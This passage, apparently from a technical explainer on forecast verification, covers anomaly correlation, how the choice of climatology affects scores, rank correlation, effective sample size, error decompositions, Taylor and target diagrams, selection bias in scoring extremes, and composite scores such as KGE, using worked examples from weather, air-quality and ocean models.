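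Averaging over regions before calculating a spatial correlation makes the result depend on where the region boundaries are drawn. Huang simulated two variables with a correlation of 0.35 at fine scale and grouped 400 small areas into 20 connected zones. The correlation between zone averages ranged from −0.95 to +1.00, depending on how a search procedure drew the zones. Such extremes are less likely when the boundaries are chosen without looking at the data, but the correlation can still differ from the fine-scale one.

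### Anomaly correlation

An anomaly is the difference between a value and the climatology for that place and time of year. If $c_i$ is the climatological value, the forecast and observed anomalies are $f_i = F_i - c_i$ and $o_i = O_i - c_i$. The anomaly correlation coefficient (ACC) has two versions. The uncentred version uses the anomalies as they are:

$$\mathrm{ACC}_{\mathrm{u}} = \frac{\sum w_i f_i o_i}{\sqrt{\sum w_i f_i^2 \sum w_i o_i^2}}.$$

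The centred version also subtracts the mean anomaly of each field, and is therefore the Pearson correlation of the anomalies:

$$\mathrm{ACC}_{\mathrm{c}} = \frac{\sum w_i (f_i-\bar{f})(o_i-\bar{o})}{\sqrt{\sum w_i (f_i-\bar{f})^2 \sum w_i (o_i-\bar{o})^2}}.$$

The sums usually run over the points of a map, so ACC is a spatial correlation. The weights $w_i$ are then proportional to the cosine of latitude, because the cells of a regular latitude–longitude grid get narrower towards the poles.

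Only the centred version of ACC is insensitive to forecast bias, although the World Meteorological Organization guide, *Forecast verification*, describes ACC as insensitive to it. For the guide's ten temperature forecasts and its climatology of 14 °C, the uncentred value is 0.904 and the centred value is 0.914. The centred value equals the ordinary $r$ here because the climatology is the same on all ten days. Adding 5 °C to every forecast lowers the uncentred value to 0.64 and leaves the centred value at 0.914.

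ECMWF's *Score definitions and requirements* gives the centred formula. Thorpe (2013), in *An evaluation of recent performance of ECMWF's forecasts*, confirms that ECMWF uses it operationally and adds that the centred and uncentred versions differ little when bias is low. Several AI weather forecasting papers use the uncentred formula, including *GraphCast* (2022) and the *One2N* study by Tan and colleagues. *WeatherBench 2* (2023), a benchmark for such models, calls its score a Pearson correlation of the anomalies but gives the uncentred formula. *Deep Learning Weather Models for Subregional Ocean Forecasting* (2025) uses the centred formula.

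They also treat constant forecasts differently. A climatological forecast has anomalies that are all zero, so the formula gives 0/0, as it does for forecast C. *WeatherBench 2* gives such a forecast an ACC of zero, while Tan and colleagues leave such values undefined.

### The choice of climatology

An ACC also depends on the years used to compute the climatology. *GraphCast* uses 1993 to 2016, while Tan and colleagues use 2016 to 2020. Tan and colleagues average values at the same time of day within 30 days of the calendar date, and apply this climatology to every model in a comparison.

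An outdated climatology can raise the uncentred ACC. If the climatology for the ten temperatures were 10 °C instead of 14 °C, perhaps because it came from a colder period, the uncentred ACC would rise from 0.904 to 0.924. Most forecasts and observations would then be warmer than the climatology, and these shared positive anomalies would raise the score. Centring removes the effect of a uniform shift, but not of one that varies across the map.

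Estimating the climatology from too few years causes a similar problem, because the error in the estimate enters both the forecast anomaly and the observed anomaly and creates a correlation between them. If the climatology at each point is the average of five independent past values, and the forecasts and observations are unrelated but have the same variance, the expected correlation is about (1/5)/(1 + 1/5), or 0.17. With 20 values it falls to 0.05. Including neighbouring dates, as Tan and colleagues do, reduces this error, but each extra day helps less than an independent value would because consecutive days are similar.

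Seasonal forecasters often subtract a separate climatology from the forecasts, calculated from the same model's past forecasts. *Unbiased evaluation and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies* (Roberts and Leutbecher, 2024) explains that this removes the model's systematic bias, and compares climatologies that include the year being scored with climatologies that leave it out. For a record of $M$ years, leaving it out multiplies every anomaly by $M/(M-1)$, so with five years the RMSE of the anomalies is 25% larger. The correlation at a single place and calendar date does not change, because both series are multiplied by the same number.

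### Anomaly correlation at the European weather centre

ECMWF has long tracked its progress with ACC. In the user guide for its current forecasting system, ECMWF calls ACC for the northern hemisphere outside the tropics a primary headline score of its control forecast, the single unperturbed forecast in the ensemble. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) uses as its measure the lead time at which the ACC for geopotential height at 500 hPa falls below 80%, comparing forecasts with an analysis, which is a gridded estimate of the actual state of the atmosphere. ECMWF also uses ACC to evaluate its AI forecasts, and its *Scorecard* for the second version of its AIFS Single model lists ACC beside RMSE and the standard deviation of the forecast anomalies.

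The centre's documents describe different climatologies. For medium-range scores, the user guide describes one built from forecasts of the past 20 years, rerun with the current model. Haiden and colleagues describe one from ERA-Interim, an older reconstruction of past weather. A reader comparing ACC values from the two sources should check which climatology applies.

Thorpe investigated a period when ACC was a misleading measure of progress. The ACC of ECMWF's high-resolution forecasts stayed essentially constant for more than three years from the end of 2009, although tests had shown that each new version of the model was better. RMSE largely continued to fall during that time.

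To explain the difference, Thorpe used the standard deviation of the anomalies, which meteorologists call activity. If forecasts and analyses have the same activity $s$ and bias is negligible, expanding the squared error gives $\mathrm{RMSE}^2 = 2s^2 - 2s^2\,\mathrm{ACC}$, and therefore

$$\mathrm{ACC} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{RMSE}^2}{2s^2}.$$

Typical values for six-day forecasts were an RMSE of 53 metres and an activity of 94 metres. The formula gives an ACC of 0.84, close to the reported 83%. If activity were 100 metres and RMSE stayed the same, ACC would rise to 0.86. Activity was unusually high from mid-2009 to mid-2011, which raised the scores at the start of the apparent pause and made later improvements harder to see.

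An older forecasting system that ECMWF kept unchanged showed the same temporary rise. The operational forecasts continued to improve relative to that system in both ACC and RMSE. Like RMSE divided by the standard deviation, ACC can therefore improve during a period with larger variations even if the forecasts do not.

### Curved relationships and rank correlation

Forecasts can rise whenever observations rise and still have an $r$ below 1 if the relationship is curved. Suppose a model's forecasts for the invented site match the observations up to 12 micrograms, but are 13, 14 and 15 on the days when the observations are 14, 16 and 50. The model puts all eight days in the right order, but its $r$ is 0.70.

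The Spearman rank correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. The lowest value gets rank 1, the next gets rank 2, and tied values share their average rank. If there are no ties and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks on day $i$, then

$$\rho_{\mathrm{S}} = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The flattened forecast has a rank correlation of 1. AeroCom lists this score beside the Pearson correlation, but the formula on its website uses the difference between the modelled and observed values where it should use the difference between their ranks. As written, the formula would give forecast A a score of 0.14 instead of 1.

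Using ranks limits the influence of an episode, because the value 50 counts only as the highest and could be 17 or 500 without changing the result. Switching to ranks also reverses the order of forecasts D and E.

| Forecast | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| D (exact, but misses the episode) | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| E (10 on ordinary days, exact on the episode) | 0.96 | 0.58 |

With rank correlation, the score of the forecast that reverses the ordinary days falls from 0.85 to −0.33. But rank correlation gives D 0.96, which makes it a poor score for someone who needs smog warnings. It also ignores more about the size of the errors than Pearson correlation does, since any strictly increasing transformation of the forecasts leaves it unchanged.

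Haiden and colleagues map temporal rank correlations for ECMWF's seasonal temperature forecasts from 1993 to 2016. They label the score "linear temporal (Spearman) correlation", which is confusing because rank correlation does not require a linear relationship.

### How much a year of daily data reveals

An $r$ calculated from a limited record is an estimate, and persistence makes it less certain than it would be with the same number of independent days, as it does for estimates of the observed spread.

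Medrano, Kheddar and Ramdani (2024), in *Assessing Time Series Correlation Significance*, give a standard formula for the effective sample size $\nu$, the number of independent pairs that would leave the same uncertainty:

$$\nu = \frac{n}{1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)\rho_k\gamma_k}.$$

Here $\rho_k$ is the correlation between forecasts $k$ days apart, and $\gamma_k$ is the same for the observations. If either series has no persistence, all the products are zero and no correction is needed, as *Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence* (2020) points out.

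Take a year of daily data in which both series have a correlation of 0.8 between consecutive days, falling to 0.8² after two days, 0.8³ after three and so on. Each product is then $0.64^k$. Ignoring the small correction $k/n$, the sum is 0.64/0.36 and

$$\nu \approx 365 \times \frac{1-0.64}{1+0.64} \approx 80.$$

The year contains about as much information about $r$ as 80 independent days. The Fisher transformation gives a range for $r$, because $z = \operatorname{arctanh}(r)$ is approximately normal with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{\nu-3}$. The correlation between two unrelated series would fall within ±0.10 in 95% of cases with 365 independent days, and within ±0.22 with 80.

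For an estimated $r$ of 0.70, the approximate 95% interval widens from 0.64–0.75 to 0.57–0.80. Two forecasting systems with correlations of 0.70 and 0.74 may still be distinguishable, because their errors are often similar on the same days, which can make a test of the difference more precise than the separate intervals suggest.

These intervals are rough because the formula for $\nu$ is strictly valid only for unrelated series, and the Fisher transformation assumes roughly normal data. A record with one large episode is not close to normal. A seasonal cycle should be removed first, because it creates correlations between days that are months apart.

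The autocorrelations are also estimates. In simulations, Medrano and colleagues found that very slowly varying series produced spurious correlations at long intervals, which made the usual estimate of $\nu$ too small. Their alternative calculates $\nu$ from how fast the series change, but it assumes that the series are smooth, and hourly or daily pollution data often are not.

Persistence also varies between places, so some values on a map of correlations can be much less certain than others, even when the records are equally long. *Pitfalls of Climate Network Construction* (2022) notes that the effective length of climate series depends strongly on location, and that a series whose autocorrelation approaches 1 is essentially a single observation.

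### r squared and linear correction

Many readers take $r^2$ to be the share of the observed variance that the forecasts explain. It is the share explained by the best straight line through the pairs,

$$\hat{O}_i = \bar{O} + r\,\frac{s_O}{s_F}(F_i-\bar{F}),$$

where $s_F$ is the standard deviation of the forecasts. The mean squared error of this line is $s_O^2(1-r^2)$. The forecasts as issued can do much worse, and their own share is the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency.

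| Forecast | r² | NSE as issued | RMSE as issued | RMSE after the best line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.95 | 3.00 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0.75 | 6.87 | 0 |
| D | 0.33 | 0.14 | 12.73 | 11.22 |
| E | 0.93 | 0.93 | 3.74 | 3.74 |

$r^2$ and NSE agree for forecast E because its best-fit line leaves every value unchanged. Adding another 30 to forecast A would keep $r^2$ at 1 but lower NSE to −4.76. Squaring also removes the sign of $r$, so a forecast with an $r$ of −0.9 has an $r^2$ of 0.81.

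The same algebra gives the best argument for using $r$. A constant bias or a wrong amplitude is often easy to correct, and $r$ shows how small the squared error could become after the correction. Subtracting 3 makes forecast A perfect, and doubling forecast B and then subtracting 15 makes B perfect. A developer choosing between two models to correct later may reasonably prefer the one with the higher correlation, even if its raw errors are larger. ECMWF's *Forecast verification using information and noise* argues similarly for separating a forecast's intrinsic skill from its bias, and criticises both RMSE and ACC for mixing bias with forecast uncertainty.

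But fitting the best line requires observations that nobody has when issuing the forecasts. For forecast D the line is $2F - 6$, which raises the forecast for the episode from 14 to 22 and makes six of the seven exact forecasts wrong. The RMSE falls by 12%, but few users would accept the new errors in return.

A fairer test is to fit the line on one period and apply it to another. The corrections for A and B are still exact when fitted on the first seven days, and both give 50 on the eighth. For D, the line fitted on those seven days makes no correction, so the forecast for the episode stays at 14. For E, the seven forecasts are identical, so no line can be fitted.

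Even if the relationship is stable, estimating the slope and intercept from $n$ independent pairs raises the expected squared error on new data by a fraction of roughly $2/n$, or 2.5% for 80 pairs. A larger risk is that the relationship changes, for example when a new emissions inventory removes a bias that the correction still subtracts. The RMSE of the corrected forecasts in a later period shows how much of the improvement implied by $r$ was achieved.

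## Reading the three scores together

The mean squared error (MSE), which is the square of the RMSE, splits exactly into a part from bias, a part from the wrong amount of variation and a part from imperfect correlation. To derive the split, write each error as the difference between the means plus the difference between the departures from them:

$$F_i - O_i = (\bar F-\bar O) + \left[(F_i-\bar F)-(O_i-\bar O)\right].$$

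Then square both sides and average over all days. Departures from a mean average to zero, so the products that contain $\bar F-\bar O$ vanish. The average product of the two departures is the covariance, which equals $r\,s_F s_O$. This leaves

$$\mathrm{MSE} = (\bar F-\bar O)^2 + s_F^2 + s_O^2 - 2r\,s_F s_O.$$

Since $s_F^2+s_O^2 = (s_F-s_O)^2 + 2s_Fs_O$,

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \underbrace{(\bar F-\bar O)^2}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{(s_F-s_O)^2}_{\text{variation}} + \underbrace{2s_Fs_O(1-r)}_{\text{correlation}}.$$

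Forecast D has a mean of 10.5 against an observed 15, a standard deviation of 3.97 against 13.75, and an $r$ of 0.58. The difference in means contributes 20.25 to the mean squared error, the difference in standard deviations contributes 95.6, and the imperfect correlation contributes 46.1. The total is 162, which equals $36^2/8$ because D has a single error of 36 across eight forecasts.

### What each pattern points to

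The table gives the three scores for all five forecasts, followed by the ratio of the standard deviations and the parts of the MSE.

| Forecast | NMB | RMSE/IQR | r | $s_F/s_O$ | Bias part | Variation part | Correlation part | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (3 too high every day) | +20% | 0.43 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| B (half of each departure) | 0% | 0.98 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 47.3 | 0 | 47.3 |
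| C (15 every day) | 0% | 1.96 | undefined | 0 | 0 | 189 | 0 | 189 |
| D (misses the episode) | −30% | 1.82 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 20.3 | 95.6 | 46.1 | 162 |
| E (exact on the episode only) | 0% | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.3 | 13.7 | 14 |

All of forecast A's error is in the bias part, so subtracting a constant will remove it. The split also distinguishes A from a forecast that is 20% too high every day, which has the same NMB. That forecast equals the observations multiplied by 1.2, so its departures from the mean are also 20% larger, which adds a variation part of 7.6.

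Forecast B has zero bias and a perfect correlation but an RMSE of almost one IQR, which points to swings of the wrong size. C's undefined correlation shows that the forecast never varies. Nearly all of E's small error is in the correlation part, because E does not distinguish between the ordinary days.

Forecast D is too low overall, varies too little and correlates poorly, all because it missed the episode. The parts describe statistical features of the errors, not their causes, and a single bad day can affect all of them.

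A correlation part of zero does not mean the timing is good either. Forecast C's correlation part is zero only because its standard deviation is zero. Damping any positively correlated forecast shrinks this part without changing $r$.

The split is also not the only exact one. Another is

$$\mathrm{MSE} = (\bar F-\bar O)^2 + (s_F - r\,s_O)^2 + s_O^2(1-r^2),$$

in which the last term is the error that remains after the best linear correction. For D this gives 20.25 + 15.75 + 126. The wrong amount of variation therefore accounts for 59% of D's error by the first formula and 10% by the second. A statement that most of a model's error "comes from variability" has no clear meaning without the formula.

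### Two forecasts with the same scores

The three scores overlap. A reader who knows the mean, standard deviation and IQR of the observations can convert NMB to the mean bias and the normalised RMSE to the RMSE. The only unknown left in the identity is the forecast's standard deviation. Solving the quadratic equation gives

$$s_F = r\,s_O \pm \sqrt{\mathrm{RMSE}^2 - \mathrm{MB}^2 - s_O^2(1-r^2)}.$$

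For forecast B the solutions are 6.87 and 20.62. The first belongs to B, which has half of each observed departure from the mean, and the second belongs to a forecast with one and a half times each departure. Both forecasts have an NMB of 0%, a normalised RMSE of 0.98 and an $r$ of 1, but B gives 32.5 for the episode and the second forecast gives 67.5. The second forecast also gives −1.5 on the cleanest day, which is impossible for a concentration but not for a temperature. Adding the ratio $s_F/s_O$ to the published scores would show which of the two forecasts they describe.

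The formula also provides a check on published results. The expression under the square root cannot be negative, so RMSE divided by $s_O$ can never be less than $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. For an $r$ of 0.70 the minimum is 0.71, so a paper that reports this $r$ with a ratio of 0.60 must contain a mistake or have used different pairs for the two scores. The check does not work for scores averaged over several sites.

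*In search of a new paradigm for evaluating models* (Solazzo, Hogrefe and Galmarini, 2017) criticises error, bias and correlation more broadly as measures of air-quality models. It calls such metrics interdependent, because they repeat some of the same information, and underdetermined, because they do not identify a unique kind of error. The algebra above supports both points. The paper also calls the metrics incomplete, because it is unclear how many would describe the error fully.

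Their complaint comes from a long series of model comparisons in Europe and North America, over which the participating models' average ozone error did not fall. Solazzo and colleagues apply the same split of the MSE separately to slow changes, weather systems lasting several days, the daily cycle and faster fluctuations. In their latest comparison, bias made up the largest share of the ozone error, followed by errors in the timing of the daily cycle. Splitting the error this way narrows the search for causes, although they acknowledge that it still cannot attribute an error to a particular process with certainty.

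### Taylor and target diagrams

Two widely used diagrams show the parts of the error graphically. Taylor (2000), in *Summarizing Multiple Aspects of Model Performance in a Single Diagram*, starts from the centred RMSE, which is the RMSE after subtracting each series' own mean. Its square is

$$s_F^2+s_O^2-2s_Fs_O\,r.$$

This is the law of cosines for a triangle whose sides $s_F$ and $s_O$ meet at an angle with cosine $r$. On a Taylor diagram, a forecast's distance from the origin is its standard deviation, and the cosine of its angle from the horizontal axis is its correlation with the observations. The observations are a point on that axis at distance $s_O$ from the origin, and the distance between the two points is the centred RMSE.

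Taylor used the diagram to compare the annual cycle of rainfall over India in 28 climate models. Three models had similarly high correlations, but the seasonal swing was much too small in one and far too large in another. A fourth had a reasonable swing but a monsoon that came too early, which lowered its correlation. These differences had been very hard to see on a graph with all 28 curves.

The diagram omits bias, so forecast A would lie exactly on the observation point. Jolliff, Kindle and colleagues (2009), in *Summary diagrams for coupled hydrodynamic-ecosystem model skill assessment*, found this problem when comparing an ocean model with satellite data from the Gulf of Mexico. Of three modelled quantities, chlorophyll was closest to the observation point, yet the model consistently overestimated it.

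The target diagram has the bias on the vertical axis and the centred RMSE on the horizontal axis, both divided by $s_O$. The distance from the centre is the total RMSE divided by $s_O$. A centred RMSE is never negative, so the left side of the diagram can be used for forecasts that vary too little and the right side for those that vary too much. Forecast B lies at −0.5 on the horizontal axis and the exaggerated forecast with the same three scores lies at +0.5, so the diagram separates them. However, a reader cannot obtain $r$ from the position alone.

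*Performance criteria for the benchmarking of air quality model regulatory applications* (Pederzoli, Thunis and colleagues, 2011) proposed the target diagram as a test for models used in European regulation. Each monitoring station is a point, and at least 90% of the points must lie inside a circle. The radius is 1 for daily particle concentrations and 0.8 for ozone. Inside the circle of radius 1, the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) and the correlation are both positive.

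Forecast D would pass this test for particles, at a distance of 0.93 from the centre, despite missing the only episode. It would also meet most of the supplementary criteria that Pederzoli and colleagues propose as a first guess. Its $r$ is above 0.5, its fractional bias is well within 60%, and far more than half of its values are within a factor of two of the observations. It would fail only the requirement that the forecast standard deviation be within 50% of the observed one. Eight days are too few for a regulatory test, but the example shows why a criterion for variation is useful.

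Jolliff and colleagues also noticed that the centred RMSE can be lower for forecasts that vary less than the observations. For a given positive $r$, it is smallest when $s_F = r\,s_O$. If $r$ is 0.6, the centred RMSE is 0.89 $s_O$ for a forecast that varies as much as the observations and 0.80 $s_O$ for one that varies 60% as much. Jolliff and colleagues regard this as a potential inconsistency in the score.

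Whether a forecast should vary less than the observations depends on its purpose. If a forecaster is asked for the mean of the possible outcomes, the forecasts should vary less, because the unpredictable part averages out. Averaging an ensemble has this effect. The same forecasts would poorly suit a user who needs realistic highs and lows.

### A peak one step early

Suppose four successive observations are 0, 0, 10 and 0, and a forecaster predicts the peak's height correctly but places it one step too early. The table compares this forecast with three others.

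| Forecast | NMB | RMSE | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 10, 0, 0 (peak one step early) | 0% | 7.07 | −0.33 |
| 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 (flat) | 0% | 4.33 | undefined |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 (no peak) | −100% | 5.00 | undefined |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 (low, broad peak) | 0% | 3.54 | 0.58 |

The forecast with the early peak has the worst RMSE, although it is the only one with a peak of the right height. It is penalised once for predicting a peak that did not occur and again for missing the one that did, which meteorologists call the double penalty. A forecast with no peak is penalised only for the miss. The forecast that spreads half the peak over two steps has the best RMSE and correlation.

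An hour's error may hardly matter to a reservoir operator who needs to know that a flood is coming this afternoon. The forecast with the early peak is the most useful one for the operator, but that forecast could be useless to someone closing a road at a particular hour. Judging forecasts by the ordinary scores implicitly assumes that exact timing matters, as it does for the road closure.

Shifting the forecast by one step and recalculating the correlation would reveal the problem here, since $r$ would rise to 1. Analysts can also score the height and the time of each peak separately. Unpaired peak accuracy, a measure in the review by Simon and colleagues, compares the highest forecast with the highest observation wherever and whenever each occurred. The early peak would have an error of 0% on this measure, as would any forecast peak of the right height in the wrong week, so the timing error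 needs a separate score.

### Scoring only the high days

Analysts who care about episodes often recalculate the scores for days with high observations. Simon and colleagues did this with daily maximum 8-hour ozone concentrations from an air-quality model. They scored the model separately for four American regions in each of five ozone seasons (May to September, 2002 to 2006), giving 20 region-years.

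The median NMB was +6.1% across all days, −6.9% on days with observed ozone above 60 parts per billion (ppb), and −11.1% on days above 75 ppb. The median $r^2$ for the same three groups fell from 0.62 to 0.29 to 0.19. Simon and colleagues concluded that the model captured ozone concentrations less well on days when they were very high or very low than on days in the middle of the range.

An ideal forecast would show much the same pattern, where "ideal" means that the forecast equals the average of all the outcomes still possible given what the forecaster knows. Each observation is that forecast plus an unpredictable part that averages zero. Choosing the days with the highest observations favours days when the unpredictable part was positive, so even an ideal forecast is too low on average on those days.

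*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates this with simulated data. The observations have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, one third of which is predictable. The perfect forecast gives the predictable part exactly, yet it averages only 0.67 when the observation is 2. A deliberately bad competitor, the "extremist" forecast, always adds 2.5 to the perfect forecast.

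Over 10,000 cases, the perfect forecast had an MSE of 0.67 and the extremist 6.96. On the highest 5% of observations, the perfect forecast had an MSE of 2.12 and the extremist 1.61, so anyone who judged the two by extreme events alone would choose the worse forecast.

The selection also lowers the correlation, because the observations in the subset cover a narrow range while the forecasts scatter around them as much as before. In this setting, the perfect forecast's $r$ would fall from 0.58 to about 0.25.

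A rough calculation suggests that selection could explain most of the ozone results. It assumes that observed ozone is normally distributed with a mean of 47 ppb and a standard deviation of 15.5 ppb, and that the forecast is ideal except for being 2.9 ppb too high every day. These values approximately reproduce the scores for all days. The table shows the scores this forecast would get above each threshold.

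| | All days | Above 60 ppb | Above 75 ppb |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMB, reported median | +6.1% | −6.9% | −11.1% |
| NMB, ideal forecast plus 2.9 ppb | +6.2% | −7.8% | −12.4% |
| r², reported median | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| r², ideal forecast plus 2.9 ppb | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| RMSE, reported median (ppb) | 10.0 | 10.3 | 13.7 |
| RMSE, ideal forecast plus 2.9 ppb (ppb) | 10.0 | 9.6 | 12.7 |

The real model does slightly better than the hypothetical one on NMB and $r^2$ and slightly worse on RMSE. Real ozone is not exactly normally distributed, so the model may still have some weakness on high days, but these subsets are poor evidence of one. The forecasts were still too low on those days, which matters to a regulator. Adding 5 ppb to every forecast would remove most of the shortfall above 60 ppb but would make the forecasts much too high overall.

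Simon and colleagues also inferred, partly from the normalised mean absolute error, that the model performs best in the middle of the range. That error was lowest with the 60 ppb cut-off (a median of 11.6%, against 17.0% on all days), but the mean absolute error in ppb rose slightly, from 7.8 to 8.1. The percentage fell because days above 60 ppb have a higher observed mean, which is the divisor.

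### Fairer checks of extremes

One remedy is to group days by the forecast instead of the observation. If a forecast is ideal, the observations on days with forecasts above 60 ppb will have the same average as those forecasts, apart from sampling error. A difference between the two averages is therefore evidence of a real fault. However, this check cannot detect episodes that the forecaster missed. Forecast D never exceeds 16, so its failure would not appear in any group of high forecasts.

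Grouping by forecasts can also encourage manipulation when two systems compete. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, imagines an agency comparing two rainfall forecasting systems by their squared error in heavy rain. If the agency scores only the hours in which at least 20 millimetres fell, the best strategy is always to forecast the average of the outcomes above 20, however unlikely those outcomes are. If it scores the hours in which either system forecast at least 20, a forecaster who has seen the rival's forecast can sometimes gain by forecasting exactly 20 so that the hour counts.

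Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious way to emphasise extremes fairly when scoring point forecasts. Taggart found one, which keeps every day in the evaluation and splits each squared error at a threshold $a$. The upper part is

$$S_{\text{upper}} = \begin{cases} (F-O)^2 & \text{if both are at least } a,\\ (O-a)^2 & \text{if only the observation is},\\ (F-a)^2 + 2(F-a)(a-O) & \text{if only the forecast is},\\ 0 & \text{if neither is.} \end{cases}$$

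The lower part is the rest of the squared error. Each part is a consistent score for the mean, so a forecaster cannot improve their expected score by exaggerating. With a threshold of 20 micrograms, the five forecasts score as follows.

| Forecast | MSE | Lower part | Upper part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 7.9 | 1.1 |
| B | 47.3 | 9.0 | 38.3 |
| C | 189 | 76.5 | 112.5 |
| D | 162 | 49.5 | 112.5 |
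| E | 14 | 14.0 | 0 |

D does as badly as the constant forecast C on the upper part, which is appropriate for someone who needs smog warnings. The upper part also penalises false alarms. Swapping the first and last values of E, so that E predicts the episode on the wrong day, raises its upper part from 0 to 345. Taggart interprets the upper part as the average loss to users who act when the forecast exceeds some level above the threshold.

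Similar scores that give more weight to high values already existed for full probability forecasts. In the experiment by Lerch and colleagues, these scores again ranked the perfect forecast above the extremist forecast. But in their further simulations, statistical tests based on the weighted scores were generally no better at identifying the better forecast than tests based on ordinary scores.

### Single-number composites

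Some analysts prefer to combine bias, variation and correlation into one number. Hydrologists commonly use the Kling–Gupta efficiency (KGE),

$$\mathrm{KGE} = 1-\sqrt{(r-1)^2+\left(\frac{s_F}{s_O}-1\right)^2+\left(\frac{\bar F}{\bar O}-1\right)^2}.$$

A perfect forecast scores 1. The last term is NMB squared, so KGE has the same problems as NMB when the observed mean is near zero or temperatures are in Celsius. *Improving Model Performance by Adapting the KGE Metric* (2026) describes KGE as a different way of combining the components of the MSE, and notes that hydrologists still use MSE and NSE despite long-standing criticism.

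Knoben, Freer and Woods (2019) show in *Inherent benchmark or not?* that a constant forecast of the observed mean has a KGE of $1-\sqrt{2}$, or about −0.41. Such a forecast has the right mean and no variation, and its undefined correlation is best treated as 0. A forecast with a KGE of −0.2 is therefore better than the observed mean by this measure, although many readers assume that a negative KGE means a forecast is worse than the mean, as a negative NSE does.

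KGE and NSE have no fixed conversion between them. Knoben and colleagues added a constant to the observed flows of several rivers and scored the result as if it were a simulation. In a river with little variation, adding 39% of the mean flow gave a KGE of 0.61 and an NSE of −0.95. In a river with very large variation, adding 97% of the mean flow gave a KGE of 0.03 and an NSE of 0.96. The constant added to the second river was only 0.7 millimetres per day, which is tiny compared with its floods.

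KGE and NSE also favour different amounts of variation in the predictions. *Kling-Gupta linear regression* by Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2026) compares linear models fitted to maximise NSE with models fitted to maximise KGE. On the data used for fitting, both have the right mean and the same correlation with the observations, but the KGE model's predictions are more spread out, varying as much as the observations. No linear model of this kind maximises both scores unless the fit is perfect.

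For an unbiased forecast with an $r$ of 0.6, the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) is highest, at 0.36, when the forecast's standard deviation is 60% of the observed one. The Kling–Gupta efficiency (KGE) is then 0.43. Raising the forecast's standard deviation to match the observed one increases KGE to 0.60 but lowers NSE to 0.20. If $r$ is below 0.5, the forecast with the best KGE has a negative NSE. Choosing forecasts by KGE therefore avoids the damping that squared error encourages, but it results in a larger squared error.

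Errors can also cancel within KGE, as they can in NMB. Cinkus, Mazzilli and colleagues (2023) describe these counterbalancing errors as inherent to KGE and its variants. Knoben and colleagues also note that the correlation term combines the timing of peaks with the shape of their rise and fall. Users can weight the terms differently, but the score then depends heavily on the weights they choose. In the river with the 97% excess, giving the variation term five times the weight raised KGE from 0.03 to 0.81.

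Willmott's index of agreement, common in environmental science, has a stranger fault. Its formula is

$$d = 1-\frac{\sum(F_i-O_i)^2}{\sum\left(|F_i-\bar O|+|O_i-\bar O|\right)^2}.$$

The index of agreement ranges from 0 to 1, with 1 for a perfect forecast. *Loss functions arising from the index of agreement* (Tyralis and Papacharalampous, 2025) proves that the best constant forecast under this index is one standard deviation above or below the observed mean. Moving the forecast away from the mean increases both the error and the index's denominator, and up to one standard deviation the larger denominator raises the score more than the larger error lowers it.

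At the invented site, a constant forecast of 28.7 scores 0.40. A constant forecast of the observed mean, 15, scores 0, the worst possible value, even though its mean squared error is half as large.

| Forecast | NSE | KGE | Index of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| C (15 every day) | 0 | −0.41 | 0 |
| 28.7 every day | −1.00 | −0.69 | 0.40 |
| D | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
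| E | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The fault matters most for quantities that are hard to predict. As the correlation between the predictors and the observations approaches 1, models fitted with the index and with squared error become nearly identical, and Tyralis and Papacharalampous found the same when they fitted hydrological models. When prediction is difficult, the index can give a fairly good score to a forecast that contains no information. With KGE, readers can at least find the cause of a low score if the author also reports its three terms.

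### Properties that pointwise scores miss

All the scores so far compare one value at a time, so they cannot show whether forecasts of different quantities are consistent with each other. In *A Multidimensional Evaluation Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Based Ocean State Forecasts*, Zu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) examined this consistency for three AI systems, Wenhai, Skyocean and ST-base. They ran daily forecasts for the northwestern Pacific from January to April 2026, up to seven days ahead. They calculated bias, RMSE and anomaly correlation, then added checks of physics, extremes and spatial detail.

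One check compares a forecast's surface currents with those implied by the slope of its sea surface and the Earth's rotation, since the two nearly match at large scales in the real ocean. Skyocean had the smallest errors in sea level, but its currents differed from the implied ones by 0.18 metres per second on the first day and 0.14 on the seventh, compared with about 0.10 for Wenhai. In Wenhai's forecast, however, the share of water volume that was strongly unstable, with denser water on top of lighter water, rose from 0.5% to 2.7% over the week.

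Errors were generally larger for the highest and lowest tenths of the range than for all values, and Zu and colleagues conclude that the overall RMSE can hide poor performance in extremes. But they selected the extremes by the observed value, so even an ideal forecast would have larger errors there. Errors were also usually larger for cold extremes than for warm ones. This difference is more informative, because selection alone would affect both ends equally if the distribution were symmetrical.

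The double penalty appeared in the sea-level forecasts for features smaller than 70 kilometres. ST-base had a larger RMSE than Skyocean at this scale when compared with detailed satellite measurements. Zu and colleagues then compared each measurement with the range of forecast values in the surrounding 1° by 1° area, which reduces the penalty for small displacements. ST-base did better than Skyocean on this score. It also had nearly the right amount of small-scale variation, whereas Skyocean had far too little. Zu and colleagues infer that ST-base slightly misplaced some realistic features and that Skyocean smoothed them away.

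## Reducing an ensemble to one number

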